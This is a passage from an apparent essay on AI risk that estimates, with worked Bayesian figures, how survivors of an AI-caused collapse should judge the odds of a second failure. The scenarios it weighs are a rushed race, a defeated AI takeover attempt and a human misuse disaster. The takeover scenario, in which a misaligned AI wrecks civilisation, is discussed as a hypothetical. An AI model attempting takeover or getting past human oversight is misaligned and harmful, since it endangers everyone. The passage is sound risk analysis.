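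A much better reason for doubt is that the first attempt may have failed because its developers were in a hurry. Suppose a reckless race raised the chance of failure to 10% if alignment is easy and left it at 56% if alignment is hard. The first attempt would then have had a 19% chance of failing, and a failure would raise the probability that alignment is hard from 20% to only 58%. If the survivors' descendants avoided a race, their chance of failing would be about 33%, which is higher than the first developers' 19% but much lower than 52%.

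Survivors might struggle to establish that haste was to blame. They would need to know which safeguards the developers had skipped and whether those safeguards would have worked. Even if they found records that a company had cut its testing short, they might not be able to tell whether longer testing would have caught the problem.

MacAskill expects a rerun to be riskier mainly because he thinks today's society is handling AI unusually well. A failure would also weaken that reason, since it would suggest that today's society had been less competent than he supposed, and a more ordinary successor might do as well or better.

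Survivors could also learn from the failure. In the example, "hard" means hard for people using the methods of the first run, and later researchers might try other methods or move more slowly. If what they learned halved the chance of failure when alignment is hard, from 56% to 28%, the second run would have about a 26% chance of failing. Getting back to the original 12% would require cutting the 56% to about 13%, which is a large improvement to expect from the records of a failed project. But a society that knew alignment was probably hard might refuse to build powerful AI until it understood the problem better.

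Only people who knew what had happened could learn the lesson. If later generations forgot that AI caused the collapse, the danger would be just as great, but they might estimate it at 12% or less and so take fewer precautions.

### A defeated takeover and a disaster people caused

After a defeated takeover (a), survivors would have direct evidence that developers had failed to align a powerful system, so the 52% applies most clearly there. Grossi discusses a model with four layers of protection against AI catastrophe: progress might stall before AI becomes dangerous, people might ban it, alignment might work, or human oversight might catch systems that go wrong. A takeover attempt that wrecked civilisation would show that progress had not stalled in time. The same would be true for the second civilisation, so its people could not count on AI turning out to be harmless.

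If each of the four layers had an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance that all of them failed would be 1 in 16. Once people know that progress does not stall, the chance doubles to 1 in 8, even if their other estimates stay the same. Grossi argues that even someone with no information should put the chance of catastrophe higher than it first seems, because of how the layers relate to one another. Unlike a technical plateau, a ban depends on political choices that survivors could make differently.

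People's victory would be slightly encouraging. Suppose they had thought recoverable failures equally likely to make up a sixth or a half of all failures, an average of a third. Having recovered from one, they should raise that average to about 42%. The chance that a second run ended in permanent failure would then be about 31% rather than 35%. But the next AI's developers would start from the records of the last war, and the next AI might too.

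A disaster that people caused using AI (b) would be much weaker evidence about alignment. If a terrorist group designed a pathogen with a system that did exactly what it was told, the disaster would be about equally likely whether alignment was easy or hard, and the estimate for a misaligned AI on the next run would stay near 12%. If powerful systems had already worked for years without turning on their developers, the estimate might fall towards 6.5%, as it does after a success, but the same record from weaker systems would not be a real test of alignment.

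Survivors of a misuse disaster should worry more about misuse, because the disaster is evidence about how well defences can keep up with AI-designed weapons, which people don't know beforehand. If they start with 90% credence that the risk of a misuse disaster on each run is 2%, and 10% credence that it is 32%, their average estimate is 5%. After one disaster, their estimate for the next run rises to 21%. It would stay at 5% if the danger were pure chance, as MacAskill suggests pandemic risk largely is. Better alignment would not reduce the risk much, because an aligned system can still do what a murderous user intends. Survivors would need to control who could use such systems and improve their defences against disease.

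Survivors might not know which kind of disaster they had lived through. If they thought a takeover and a human-caused disaster equally likely, the figures above would give about a 32% chance of a misaligned AI causing another failure. Evidence about the cause could move that estimate to roughly 52% if the cause was a takeover, or 12% if it was human. Such evidence would be very useful, because it would help them decide which danger to prepare for.
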